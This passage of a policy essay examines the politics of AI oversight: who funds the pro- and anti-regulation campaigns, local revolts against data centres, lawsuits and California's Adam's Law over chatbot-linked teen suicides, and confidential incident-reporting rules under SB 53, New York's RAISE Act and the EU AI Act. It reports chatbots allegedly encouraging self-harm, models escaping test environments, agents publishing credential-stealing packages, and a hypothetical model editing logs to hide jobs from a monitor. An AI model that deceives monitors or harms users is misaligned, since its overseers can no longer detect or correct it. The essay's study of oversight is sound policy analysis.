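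Public First Action doesn't publish a list of its donors, so they may include small donors, but these are unlikely to have provided much of its money. Raising $20 million in ten days from gifts of $25, the amount the campaign group asked Gail for, would have taken 800,000 donors. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that describes itself as a group of workers and activists, was closer in style to a popular movement, but it spent far less, and that description doesn't show who funded it.

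The evidence therefore fits the patron account well. It also shows how much an organisation loses when a patron changes his mind, as Brockman did. The industry's side also had free riders. Many AI companies would benefit from a single federal rulebook, but Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans supplied nearly all of Leading the Future's money. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

### When a developer funds the campaign to oversee it

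Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million, making it the group's largest known donor. Scripps News reported in September that the company had supplied half of the group's $80 million. But the group had announced that total before Anthropic's July gift, so the company's share was probably closer to 40%.

The ban on using Anthropic's money in elections matters less than it seems. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that tax rules do not let a nonprofit like Public First Action make election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election work must stay below half of its spending. If the group spends $40 million of Anthropic's money on public education, it can spend almost $40 million of other donors' money on elections. Without Anthropic, those donors would have had to pay for the education as well. Anthropic's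 gifts could therefore have allowed the group to spend more on elections without paying for any of that spending.

Critics suspect Anthropic of seeking rules that would help its business, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. 404 Media reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of using Democratic states to bring in "Woke AI and other AI regulations" by the back door. Campaign-finance reformers object to the size of the spending on both sides. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises Public First Action for passing money to super PACs, which would normally have to disclose where it came from. That is awkward for a group whose main demand is more transparency from AI developers. Leading the Future faces a similar criticism in a Campaign Legal Center (2026) complaint, which alleges that its two party arms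 were illegally hiding whom they paid.

In February, Anthropic (2026) answered the charge of self-interest by saying that effective governance means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It said transparency rules should apply only to the most powerful models, to avoid holding back smaller companies. It also argued that opponents of regulation had vast resources while few groups were organising supporters. By July it wanted governments to check developers' safety claims, fine those that broke the rules, and be able to block dangerous releases.

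These are real burdens for Anthropic, and they count against the simplest version of Stigler's theory, in which an industry writes rules to keep newcomers out. But a company can still gain from a rule that costs it money. If Anthropic already does most of the testing a law requires, its rivals will pay more to comply than it will. Public First Action also campaigns for limits on AI chip exports, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The limits may be good policy, and Anthropic may sincerely want them for national security reasons, but it also has a commercial interest in them.

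The conflict of interest is sharpest for the legislators who benefit from the spending. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly won her primary after Public First spent $1.62 million supporting her. Nothing suggests that she would treat Anthropic leniently, and she has promised to demand transparency and accountability from the industry. But if an audit of Anthropic went badly, she would have to press a company whose executives and employees had helped fund the network that supported her.

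Refusing the money would not obviously have been better for oversight. The unions, consumer groups and professional associations that have their own members were mostly working on other problems, so Leading the Future would have faced little organised opposition in the primaries. Public First could reduce the conflict by naming its other donors. If those donors gave as much as its totals imply, they could afford to keep the group running if it ever needed to campaign against Anthropic.

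## Where people did mobilise: data centres and chatbot deaths

Unions and consumer groups mostly put their own members' problems first, and the pro-oversight super PACs depended on rich donors. But on two AI issues, people with little money and no lobbyists organised themselves. Residents fought plans for data centres near their homes, and parents whose children had died after long conversations with chatbots went to court and then to legislators.

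### What a data centre costs its neighbours

A data centre is a building full of computers, and AI companies need very large ones to train and run their models. A 25-megawatt site, small for AI, uses about as much electricity as 20,000 American homes. If a utility has to build power lines or plants to supply it, other customers may pay part of the cost. Many sites also evaporate water to cool the machines, and neighbours can hear the fans and backup generators.

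*How to Rein in Big Tech's Secret Data Center Deals*, by the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, cites a Bloomberg finding that wholesale electricity prices near data centres had risen 267% in five years. Wholesale power is only part of a household's bill, and prices rise for other reasons too, but people whose bills go up don't need a study to start looking for a cause.

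In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, 48% strongly, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53% opposed a nuclear plant, and that figure had never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. When Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons in April, half mentioned the use of resources, chiefly water and energy. About a fifth mentioned effects on local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned higher bills or other economic costs. Most of the remaining reasons were worries about AI itself.

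Other polls found majorities of different sizes. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) cites an August survey by the news site Heatmap in which 75% were opposed. A poll of Ohio adults by Ohio Northern University found 55% opposed, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

Someone living near a proposed data centre has a much stronger incentive to act than someone asked to give $10 to a national campaign for a monitoring law. Suppose the data centre would take $30,000 off the value of the nearest house, and a $5,000 campaign of leaflets and petition forms would raise the chance of stopping it by 20 percentage points. The owner's expected gain from the campaign is 20% of $30,000, or $6,000, which is $1,000 more than the campaign costs. In Olson's terms the neighbourhood is a privileged group, because one household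 gains enough to pay for the whole campaign even if everyone else in town free rides.

Gail lives farther from the data centre and might pay $15 more a month for electricity. She won't run a campaign over that. But if the owner of the house nearest the data centre brings a petition to her door, she can sign it in a minute. Electricity bills also already influence her vote.

### Petitions and the November votes

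A data centre usually needs a local decision, such as a zoning change or a tax break, so opponents know which officials to press and often when the hearing will be. They also need few people compared with a statewide campaign. In April 2026, 4,081 people in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted on whether to require voter approval for the city's large tax-supported developments, and 66% voted yes, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. A proposed Ohio-wide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts needed 413,487 signatures to reach the ballot.

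In Janesville, also in Wisconsin, a group called No Janesville Data Center needed 3,915 signatures to force a vote on an $8 billion project. The clerk certified 3,927, just 12 more than required, according to Ballotpedia's *Janesville, Wisconsin, voters to decide Nov. 3, 2026, initiative* (2026). One person is much more likely to change the outcome in a town of this size than in the elections Downs had in mind.

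The law can also keep residents from getting a public vote. The clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petition forms lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on a data centre's tax incentives.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other outlets' counts differ slightly. Ohio had 21 of the 41. Many measures capped power use, typically at 25 megawatts, while others paused approvals or required a public vote. Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio banned data centres outright, with 76% and 77% in favour, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The exception was Harwood, North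 Dakota, a town of under a thousand people, which rejected a rule requiring public hearings on large industrial projects.

The 40-to-1 result exaggerates national opposition to data centres, because measures reach the ballot mainly where opponents are already strong. But the average vote against data centres was 77%, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). That is close to the level of opposition in national polls, so very little of it was lost between polling and voting. By contrast, support for SB 1047 shrank once pollsters presented the other side's arguments.

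Voting on a measure takes no extra effort for someone already at the polling station, so the petitions are better evidence of demand. Citizens, not officials, started more than half of the November measures. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents of a rezoning needed 15,611 signatures to challenge it and handed in 24,053.

The campaign group Data Center Resistance told Mother Jones that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. That figure comes from one side of the dispute and is hard to check. If it is roughly right, that spending achieved very little once voters could decide a single question directly, as Stigler expected would happen in an informed vote on oil quotas.

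The votes stopped less construction than the results suggest. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and National Law Review notes that owners of existing sites may be able to charge higher rents because the new limits keep competitors out. A developer that secured its data centres early could therefore benefit from local opposition to new ones.

Opposition has still stopped or slowed a lot of data centre construction. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of projects blocked or delayed between March and June 2025, compared with $64 billion in roughly the previous ten months. Nine of the 17 projects in the later count were only delayed. According to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025), the report's author acknowledged that more disputes were likely anyway because construction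 was booming.

### Project Blue and the secrecy agreements

Project Blue was the code name for a data-centre development planned near Tucson, Arizona. Non-disclosure agreements kept officials from telling residents who would operate it or how much it would strain local resources, a serious concern in a desert city. A journalist learned that the operator was Amazon Web Services after filing a public-records request and receiving a document by mistake, according to Boondoggle's *The Secret Cost of Data Centers*. Officials then refused to confirm the name or give the document to other reporters.

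By then Pima County had already approved its part of the project. Residents objected at community meetings, and in August 2025 the city council voted unanimously to stop the project. The secrecy had become one of residents' main complaints, and city and county officials began looking at how to change their use of such agreements. The dispute continued after the vote because the developer revived the project outside the city, with a design that needed much less water.

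In Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people, residents had similar worries but found out about the project later. At least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the board that negotiated the deal had signed non-disclosure agreements. Some residents complain that they learned of the $3.6 billion project too late to stop it, according to WLRN's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026). Opponents can do little if they hear about a project after the last vote, but secrecy is not the only possible reason for the different outcomes, since Tucson is a much larger city.

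Such agreements are common. The sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found them in at least 25 of 31 Virginia projects. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Farmington residents couldn't get answers about a proposed data center* (2025) reports that one in Farmington, Minnesota, covered discussions of utility capacity. Officials therefore could not discuss the facts that residents would need to judge the effect on their bills.

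Companies have some good reasons for confidentiality early on. A developer comparing several towns doesn't want them to know which properties it is considering, and its designs may contain trade secrets. However, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) describes a conference where Stacie McDonald, who helps developers communicate with residents, called data centres the "worst kept secret ever", because construction workers tell the whole town. Neighbours get this information "free", in Downs's sense, but nobody can learn about an AI model's failed safety test by driving past the building.

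Residents can also use public-records laws, which apply to local governments but not to AI companies. In Hermantown, Minnesota, an environmental group's request uncovered hundreds of pages of correspondence about a secret "Project Loon" (Route Fifty, 2025). In Texas, after Governor Greg Abbott promised to stop issuing data-centre permits, Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Campaigners for AI oversight would like to catch and correct any safety commitments that developers break in the same way.

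By August 2026 legislators in more than a dozen states had proposed banning these secrecy agreements, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). Companies moved faster, with Microsoft giving up agreements with local governments in March, Amazon in October and OpenAI in the week of the midterms. Saxena points out that the pledges don't always bind partners and contractors. For example, an OpenAI project in Wisconsin still relies on two agreements that its partners signed.

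### The families and the chat logs

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Other families later sued too. The family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, alleges that the company's chatbots manipulated her emotions and encouraged her to isolate herself.

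In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam that April. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from asking his family for help. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that the published excerpts lacked context.

The families already had the most important record, the chat logs. A chat log contains the exact words, the date and the name of the product, and parents could find it on a child's phone or account without a whistleblower or a disclosure law. It shows which company was responsible and part of what went wrong. In the earlier example of a watchdog's $400,000 search, those were the two most expensive things to find out.

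Reporters then quoted the logs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis given to California legislators before they voted on a chatbot bill, reproduces part of Adam's last conversation, as quoted in his parents' complaint. Garcia had spoken for an earlier California bill, and she and Matthew Raine testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Legislators who doubted their accounts could read the conversations.

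A teenager who confides in a chatbot may already be in danger, so chat logs cannot show what would have happened without it. They also do not show what the company knew. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but had not alerted the police. It found her second account only after the shooting. Relatives could not have learned about the ban from her phone before the attack, because the warning was in the company's own records.

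Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products before most of the new laws took effect. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18, and OpenAI promised to let parents link their accounts to their children's and get an alert if the system detected acute distress.

### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, passed in 2025 and required companies to keep a protocol for responding to users who mention suicide. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. He feared the bill would amount to a ban and promised to work on another one the next year, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064*.

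Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. Other child-safety groups objected to both the measure and the process, and the partners dropped the measure in favour of a bill, SB 1119, also called Adam's Law. Business groups, which had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, requested changes to this bill but also called it "an important step in the right direction" in CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026).

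The Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. In a statement from Senator Steve Padilla's office, *A Victory for Children*, the bill's authors said they had worked with families throughout. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026.

From July 2027, companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and must take reasonable steps to stop it encouraging self-harm. A child harmed because a company broke the main safety rules can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Future families will therefore be more likely to have evidence like the Raines had.

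SB 1119 also requires independent child-safety audits, but legislators weakened them in the last two months. The table compares the June draft, as the Assembly committee described it, with the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | Draft of 25 June 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of audits | Every year | First by January 2029, then normally every two years |
| What the attorney general receives | The full report | A summary, with the full report available only for cause |
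| Researchers' access | Anonymised audit data, and reports under confidentiality agreements | None |
| What the public can read | A yearly report by the attorney general | A high-level summary by the company |

The draft would also have let people read the safety complaints that others had sent to a company, but the final law only lets them send their own. These documents don't show who asked for each change, and some may simply have saved the state money. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from Culpepper's work. The families' story made it hard to vote against the bill, but it gave few people a reason to watch how often an auditor would visit or who would see the report.

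Firms with revenue under $500 million are exempt from the audit duty until 2032, so the duty is not an obvious case of large companies burdening small ones.

### What people searched for

The deaths seem to have drawn attention to regulation where expert warnings had not. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the well-known open letters of 2023 and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as stories about suicides linked to chatbots filled the news.

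They explain this with two findings from psychology. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, and they pay more attention to things that could happen to them. Any parent can imagine losing a child. Many parents would also have recognised the product, since roughly half of teenagers had used companion chatbots, according to an estimate cited by the Assembly committee.

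The only evidence is the timing, and other things happened in those weeks. Leading the Future launched that month, and California's legislature was finishing its session with several AI bills pending. Search data of this kind usually shows interest relative to its peak, so "near zero" doesn't mean nobody was searching. A search also takes only a few seconds, so it is better evidence of attention than of demand.

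A named victim was evidently not enough by itself to prompt searches for "AI regulation". In the earlier Setzer case, Garcia's lawsuit of October 2024 also concerned a child's death and got wide coverage, yet these searches apparently barely changed. Perhaps people reacted more to the Raine case because far more of them used ChatGPT than Character.AI, or because it came after several similar stories.

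### Why these campaigns got started

The table compares the two issues with the monitoring of unreleased models, which has produced no similar movement.

| | Data centres | Chatbot deaths | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Modest for most residents, large for near neighbours | Immense for a few families, easy for other parents to imagine | Possibly immense for everyone, but disputed |
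| Victims | People near a known site | Named children | Unknown |
| Where to act | Council and zoning hearings, local ballots | Courts and state legislatures | Mainly legislatures |
| Records | Permits, utility filings and officials' letters | Chat logs that families can find | Mostly in the company's hands |

Both campaigns fit the prediction that people mobilise most readily when the harm is local or the victims are identifiable. They are not a strict test of it, because they stand out for having succeeded. Boyce is a useful check because its residents faced a local harm but had no timely information and no remaining venue for stopping the project.

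Established organisations also helped, as one would expect from Olson's theory. Environmental groups filed records requests, and groups campaigning against social media's effects on children, such as Mothers Against Media Addiction, supported SB 1119.

Neither campaign needed an incident report or audit from a frontier developer, which counts against the claim that people cannot mobilise without such records. But residents and parents had good substitutes, because data centres need permits and chatbots leave customers with transcripts. When a model escapes from a test environment inside a company, outsiders have neither kind of record.

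### Whether the pressure reaches the developers' own models

Adam's Law comes closer to monitoring frontier developers than any of the data-centre measures do. The Assembly committee says that general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini can count as companion chatbots, so some frontier developers will have to open their documents to outside auditors. But those auditors will check compliance with child-safety rules and will have no reason to ask whether a thief could copy the model's weights. The law also exempts chatbots that a company provides only to its own staff for work, so it doesn't cover internal models.

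Town councils can refuse to rezone land for data centres but have no authority to inspect AI models. The local measures concerned electricity, facility size, public input and the pace of approvals. Even in Memphis, where Black-led community groups challenged an xAI facility, the dispute was about pollution and the lack of public oversight of the site. However, permits and utility filings help researchers estimate a developer's computing power, which is useful to regulators whose rules depend on it.

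Some evidence supports Trippenbach and colleagues' view that such campaigns build lasting pressure for broader rules. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, describing what chatbots had said to children. They also asked for safety tests before any model's release and procedures to recall products that the companies could not make safe, and these requests covered adults as well. In the CBS News exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed data centres near them, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. An organiser who meets people through a zoning fight may therefore find many of them willing to hear about model testing, though the poll doesn't show that any would campaign for it.

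The opposite view is that these campaigns divert attention to siting and child safety, and let developers settle them with minor concessions. A company can drop its secrecy agreements, pay for its own power lines and add parental controls without letting anyone examine an unreleased model. If Ohio towns refuse a data centre, the company can build it in another state and train the same model without any additional testing. The White House's March 2026 proposal closely fits this view. It would have preserved state powers over siting and child protection, allowing Congress to satisfy both movements while still ending state monitoring of developers.

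Some supporters of AI think the backlash is itself harmful. City Journal, published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that construction bans and refused permits will delay a technology that often benefits the least experienced workers most. This objection applies much more strongly to a ban on data centres than to audits, which need not stop anyone from using AI.

The diversion argument is weaker for ordinary people, because most of them were not working on developer oversight anyway. Gail took nothing away from the audit campaign by signing a data-centre petition, since she had thrown out the campaign's letter. Legislators have less time to spare, but in 2026 California's legislators passed SB 1119 as well as two laws on AI auditors and verifiers, AB 1405 and SB 813, which Mondaq describes. Child-safety audits will give those auditors paid work and a reason to lobby for more.

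## Incident reports the public cannot read: California's SB 53 and similar laws

The parents behind Adam's Law found their evidence on their children's phones, but outsiders have no similar evidence when a model fails inside the company that built it. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report their most serious failures to the state, but the public cannot read the reports. Similar laws in New York and Illinois, which take effect in January 2027, also keep the reports from the public.

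### What a developer has to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gets at a frontier model's weights without permission, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
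4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

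The first three categories apply only after harm has occurred. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would probably have nothing to report. Only the fourth covers an earlier warning sign, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* argues that no developer can judge with confidence whether a model's deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The reporting duty also covers only models above the computing threshold. The institute expects that, as training becomes more efficient, models below the threshold will outperform today's best.

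### The path of one report

Suppose a developer called Larkmoor uses an unreleased model to improve its training software, and an engineer discovers that the model has been editing its activity logs to hide unapproved jobs from a monitoring program. Nobody has been hurt, so Larkmoor's lawyers have to decide whether the deception meets the test in the fourth category, and if they decide it doesn't, Larkmoor files no report.

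If they decide that it does, Larkmoor has 15 days from the discovery, until 18 March, to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The reporting form calls for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Larkmoor can send more later but does not have to. The office must review the report, but the institute points out that SB 53 gives the office no power to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

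The office or the attorney general may then pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the company's cybersecurity. According to the institute, they have no authority to share it with other developers exposed to the same failure. Airlines had a similar gap in 1974, when United warned its own pilots about the approach to Dulles but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

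A reporter who asks the office for Larkmoor's report won't get it, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act. How the exemption applies to copies is less clear. The Public Records Act doesn't cover the legislature, which has its own open-records law, and SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid a legislator who receives a report from talking about it. A copy sent to the federal government would fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act, but the company could claim the exemption for confidential business information.

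Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and the legislature a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The office will also publish the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Larkmoor's incident would probably first appear as part of a total in the January 2028 report, ten months after the engineer's discovery.

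A low total will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that little went wrong, that companies missed what did, or that most failures fell outside the definition. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which closely follows an announcement by Governor Newsom, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If almost none of them injured anyone, the first yearly report could show few incidents or none, and an opponent of regulation could cite it as official evidence that AI is safe.

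The total could also shrink for a purely legal reason. The office can designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's, even if that rule does not require any reports to California. A developer that chose to follow the federal rule would then comply with SB 53 without filing a report in the state.

### The other confidential records

Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries get the strictest protection, as they are exempt from public-records requests and only staff with a specific need to know may see them. Even those staff may learn little from them, since the summaries cover only the assessments a company decides to carry out. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a developer can limit what the state learns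 by assessing its risks less carefully.

Employees' reports to the attorney general are also exempt from public disclosure. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who report dangers, but the term covers only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. It therefore does little for employees who talk to the press, the source of much of what the public learned about unreleased models in 2026.

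The office must also give members of the public a way to file incident reports. It must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review those from the public. The yearly total covers reviewed incidents, so it leaves out any report the office doesn't review. The exemption also seems to cover the public's reports. If forty people reported the same fault, none of them could learn about the other reports from the office, and they would lack the common knowledge that might have led them to complain together.

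Few outsiders will have anything to report. A bystander might witness an injury, but only Larkmoor's staff could know that a model had edited its logs. SB 53 provides a weak form of fire-alarm oversight because it lets people submit complaints without giving them the information they need to write one or any right to a reply.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, and Illinois's SB 315 use much the same definitions as SB 53. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the three laws have in effect set a national standard. The table compares their reporting rules with those of the EU's AI Act. The Illinois rules come from the text of the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the New York rules from a detailed restatement of the law by IRMI, which publishes research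 on risk and insurance.

| Law | Normal deadline | Who receives the report | Can the public request it? | Regular public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No, exempt from the Public Records Act | Yearly anonymised totals from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No, exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law | Yearly anonymised totals from 2028 |
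| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | No, exempt from the Freedom of Information Act | Yearly anonymised totals from 2029 |
| EU, AI Act | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office | Yes, but the Commission can refuse | None required |

All three American laws have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline can start running once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so Larkmoor's lawyers would have less time to argue about whether one had occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the 72-hour deadline among the state's marked departures from California's law.

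New York also filled some gaps in SB 53. A developer that reports under a designated federal rule must send New York a copy at the same time. The state office may share reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and shared reports stay exempt from disclosure. This exemption helps officials share information, and it closes a route by which a campaigner might have obtained a copy.

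Illinois has the longest list of exempt records, including incident reports, internal-use summaries, employees' reports, unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers. Developers will still have to publish redacted versions of their audits. The yearly reports in Illinois and New York may also include anything the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so officials in those states would have more room than California's to explain a pattern of failures.

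The EU rules are less clear. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for finished AI systems, then applied it unchanged to general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude many cyberattacks.

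The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, does the same and gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Neither document is binding. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and it is uncertain whether it covers a model used only inside the company that developed it.

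Developers therefore have some freedom to decide what they must report to the AI Office. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a library of software for programmers, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, although it did report the break-in at Hugging Face two months later. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute attributes this at least partly to the legal uncertainty.

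The EU differs in principle from the American states on public access to incident reports. The AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets and other protected information confidential, but the Commission is also subject to the EU's general law on access to documents, so anyone in the EU can ask for a report. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. NHTSA did not weigh public benefit against harm to companies in this way when it decided which car-defect data to withhold. The EU test may not help much in practice, because European courts have let the Commission presume that whole classes of investigation files are confidential.

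### What outsiders can read instead

SB 53 does make developers publish some documents. A large developer must post a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, when it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. The developer must follow the framework, review it at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The framework gives campaigners, for the first time in an American state, a set of promises that the attorney general can enforce.

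Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Some of the required contents are trivial, such as the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why.

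A company must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to someone outside the company, so Larkmoor would not need one for its unreleased model. Its framework would describe in general terms how the company manages internal use, while the state government would hold the record of what went wrong. A campaigner could read Larkmoor's promise to monitor its models closely without learning that a model had evaded the monitoring.

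Outsiders learn about actual failures mostly from public databases. Volunteers and editors at the nonprofit-run AI Incident Database collect accounts, largely from the press, of AI causing harm or nearly causing it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news stories worldwide. Both databases name companies and link to the original articles, which makes them much more useful to a campaigner than an anonymised total.

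Incident databases built from news stories are skewed by what journalists cover. Suppose that in one year chatbots sold to the public and internal models each cause 100 serious failures, and reporters hear about 30 of the chatbot failures but only two of the internal ones. The database will show fifteen times as many failures from chatbots as from internal models. If newspapers then double their coverage of AI and nothing else changes, it will show twice as many incidents. Such databases are therefore a poor guide to whether AI became more dangerous in 2026, when press interest rose sharply.

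Databases of press stories are biased, as public attention is, towards harms with identifiable victims. Compulsory reports could correct for this, because a developer has to file them even if nobody else has noticed the failure. An anonymised total corrects for it only slightly, because nobody can match it to the stories in a database to see which incidents the press missed.

### What officials gain and campaigners lose

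The final section of SB 53 justifies the secrecy on the grounds that the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to withhold a detailed account of a security flaw while engineers are fixing it, but a weaker one for permanently withholding a date and a short, plain description. If a future law required more detailed reports, the case for redacting parts of them would be stronger, but California has applied the strictest protection to reports that contain very little.

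Officials can expect more incident reports if companies trust them to keep the reports confidential. How much this trust matters depends on the penalty for failing to report. In California, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. New York's fines are up to $3 million after the first violation, as are Illinois's, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. The California and New York penalties apply only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under these laws if they don't.

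Suppose that filing a confidential report costs Larkmoor $100,000 in legal work and meetings, and that the attorney general has a 20% chance of finding out about an incident it hides. The expected penalty for hiding it is at most $200,000, so Larkmoor files. If the report were public and the publicity cost the company $5 million, hiding the incident would be cheaper unless the penalty rose above $25 million. On these invented figures, a small fine is enough to make Larkmoor report only if the report stays confidential. To get both publication and honest reporting, California would have needed much heavier penalties or a better chance of catching companies that stayed silent.

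Officials can also compare incidents across companies, which no outsider can do. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see this kind of evidence as the main point of SB 53. Policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. Company reports are meant to ease this dilemma by showing officials which risks are real.

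The evidence helps only if officials read it carefully and act on it, and the public has almost no way to check that they do. If the Office of Emergency Services overlooked a danger in its files, as NHTSA did with GM's ignition switches, a yearly total would not reveal it. The few experts who might notice often change employers. By the time Singer and colleagues published, one contributor had moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and a member of their advisory group to OpenAI. These moves are a reason to want some readers who work for neither the state nor the industry, though they don't show that any of these people would favor a company.

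The most important detail campaigners lose is the company's name. Without it, the watchdog in the earlier example would not find its search worthwhile. Campaigners also cannot compare a developer's published promises with its conduct, which is the most natural use of a safety framework. Legislators who receive a report could make the comparison themselves, but the office has no duty to send them one.

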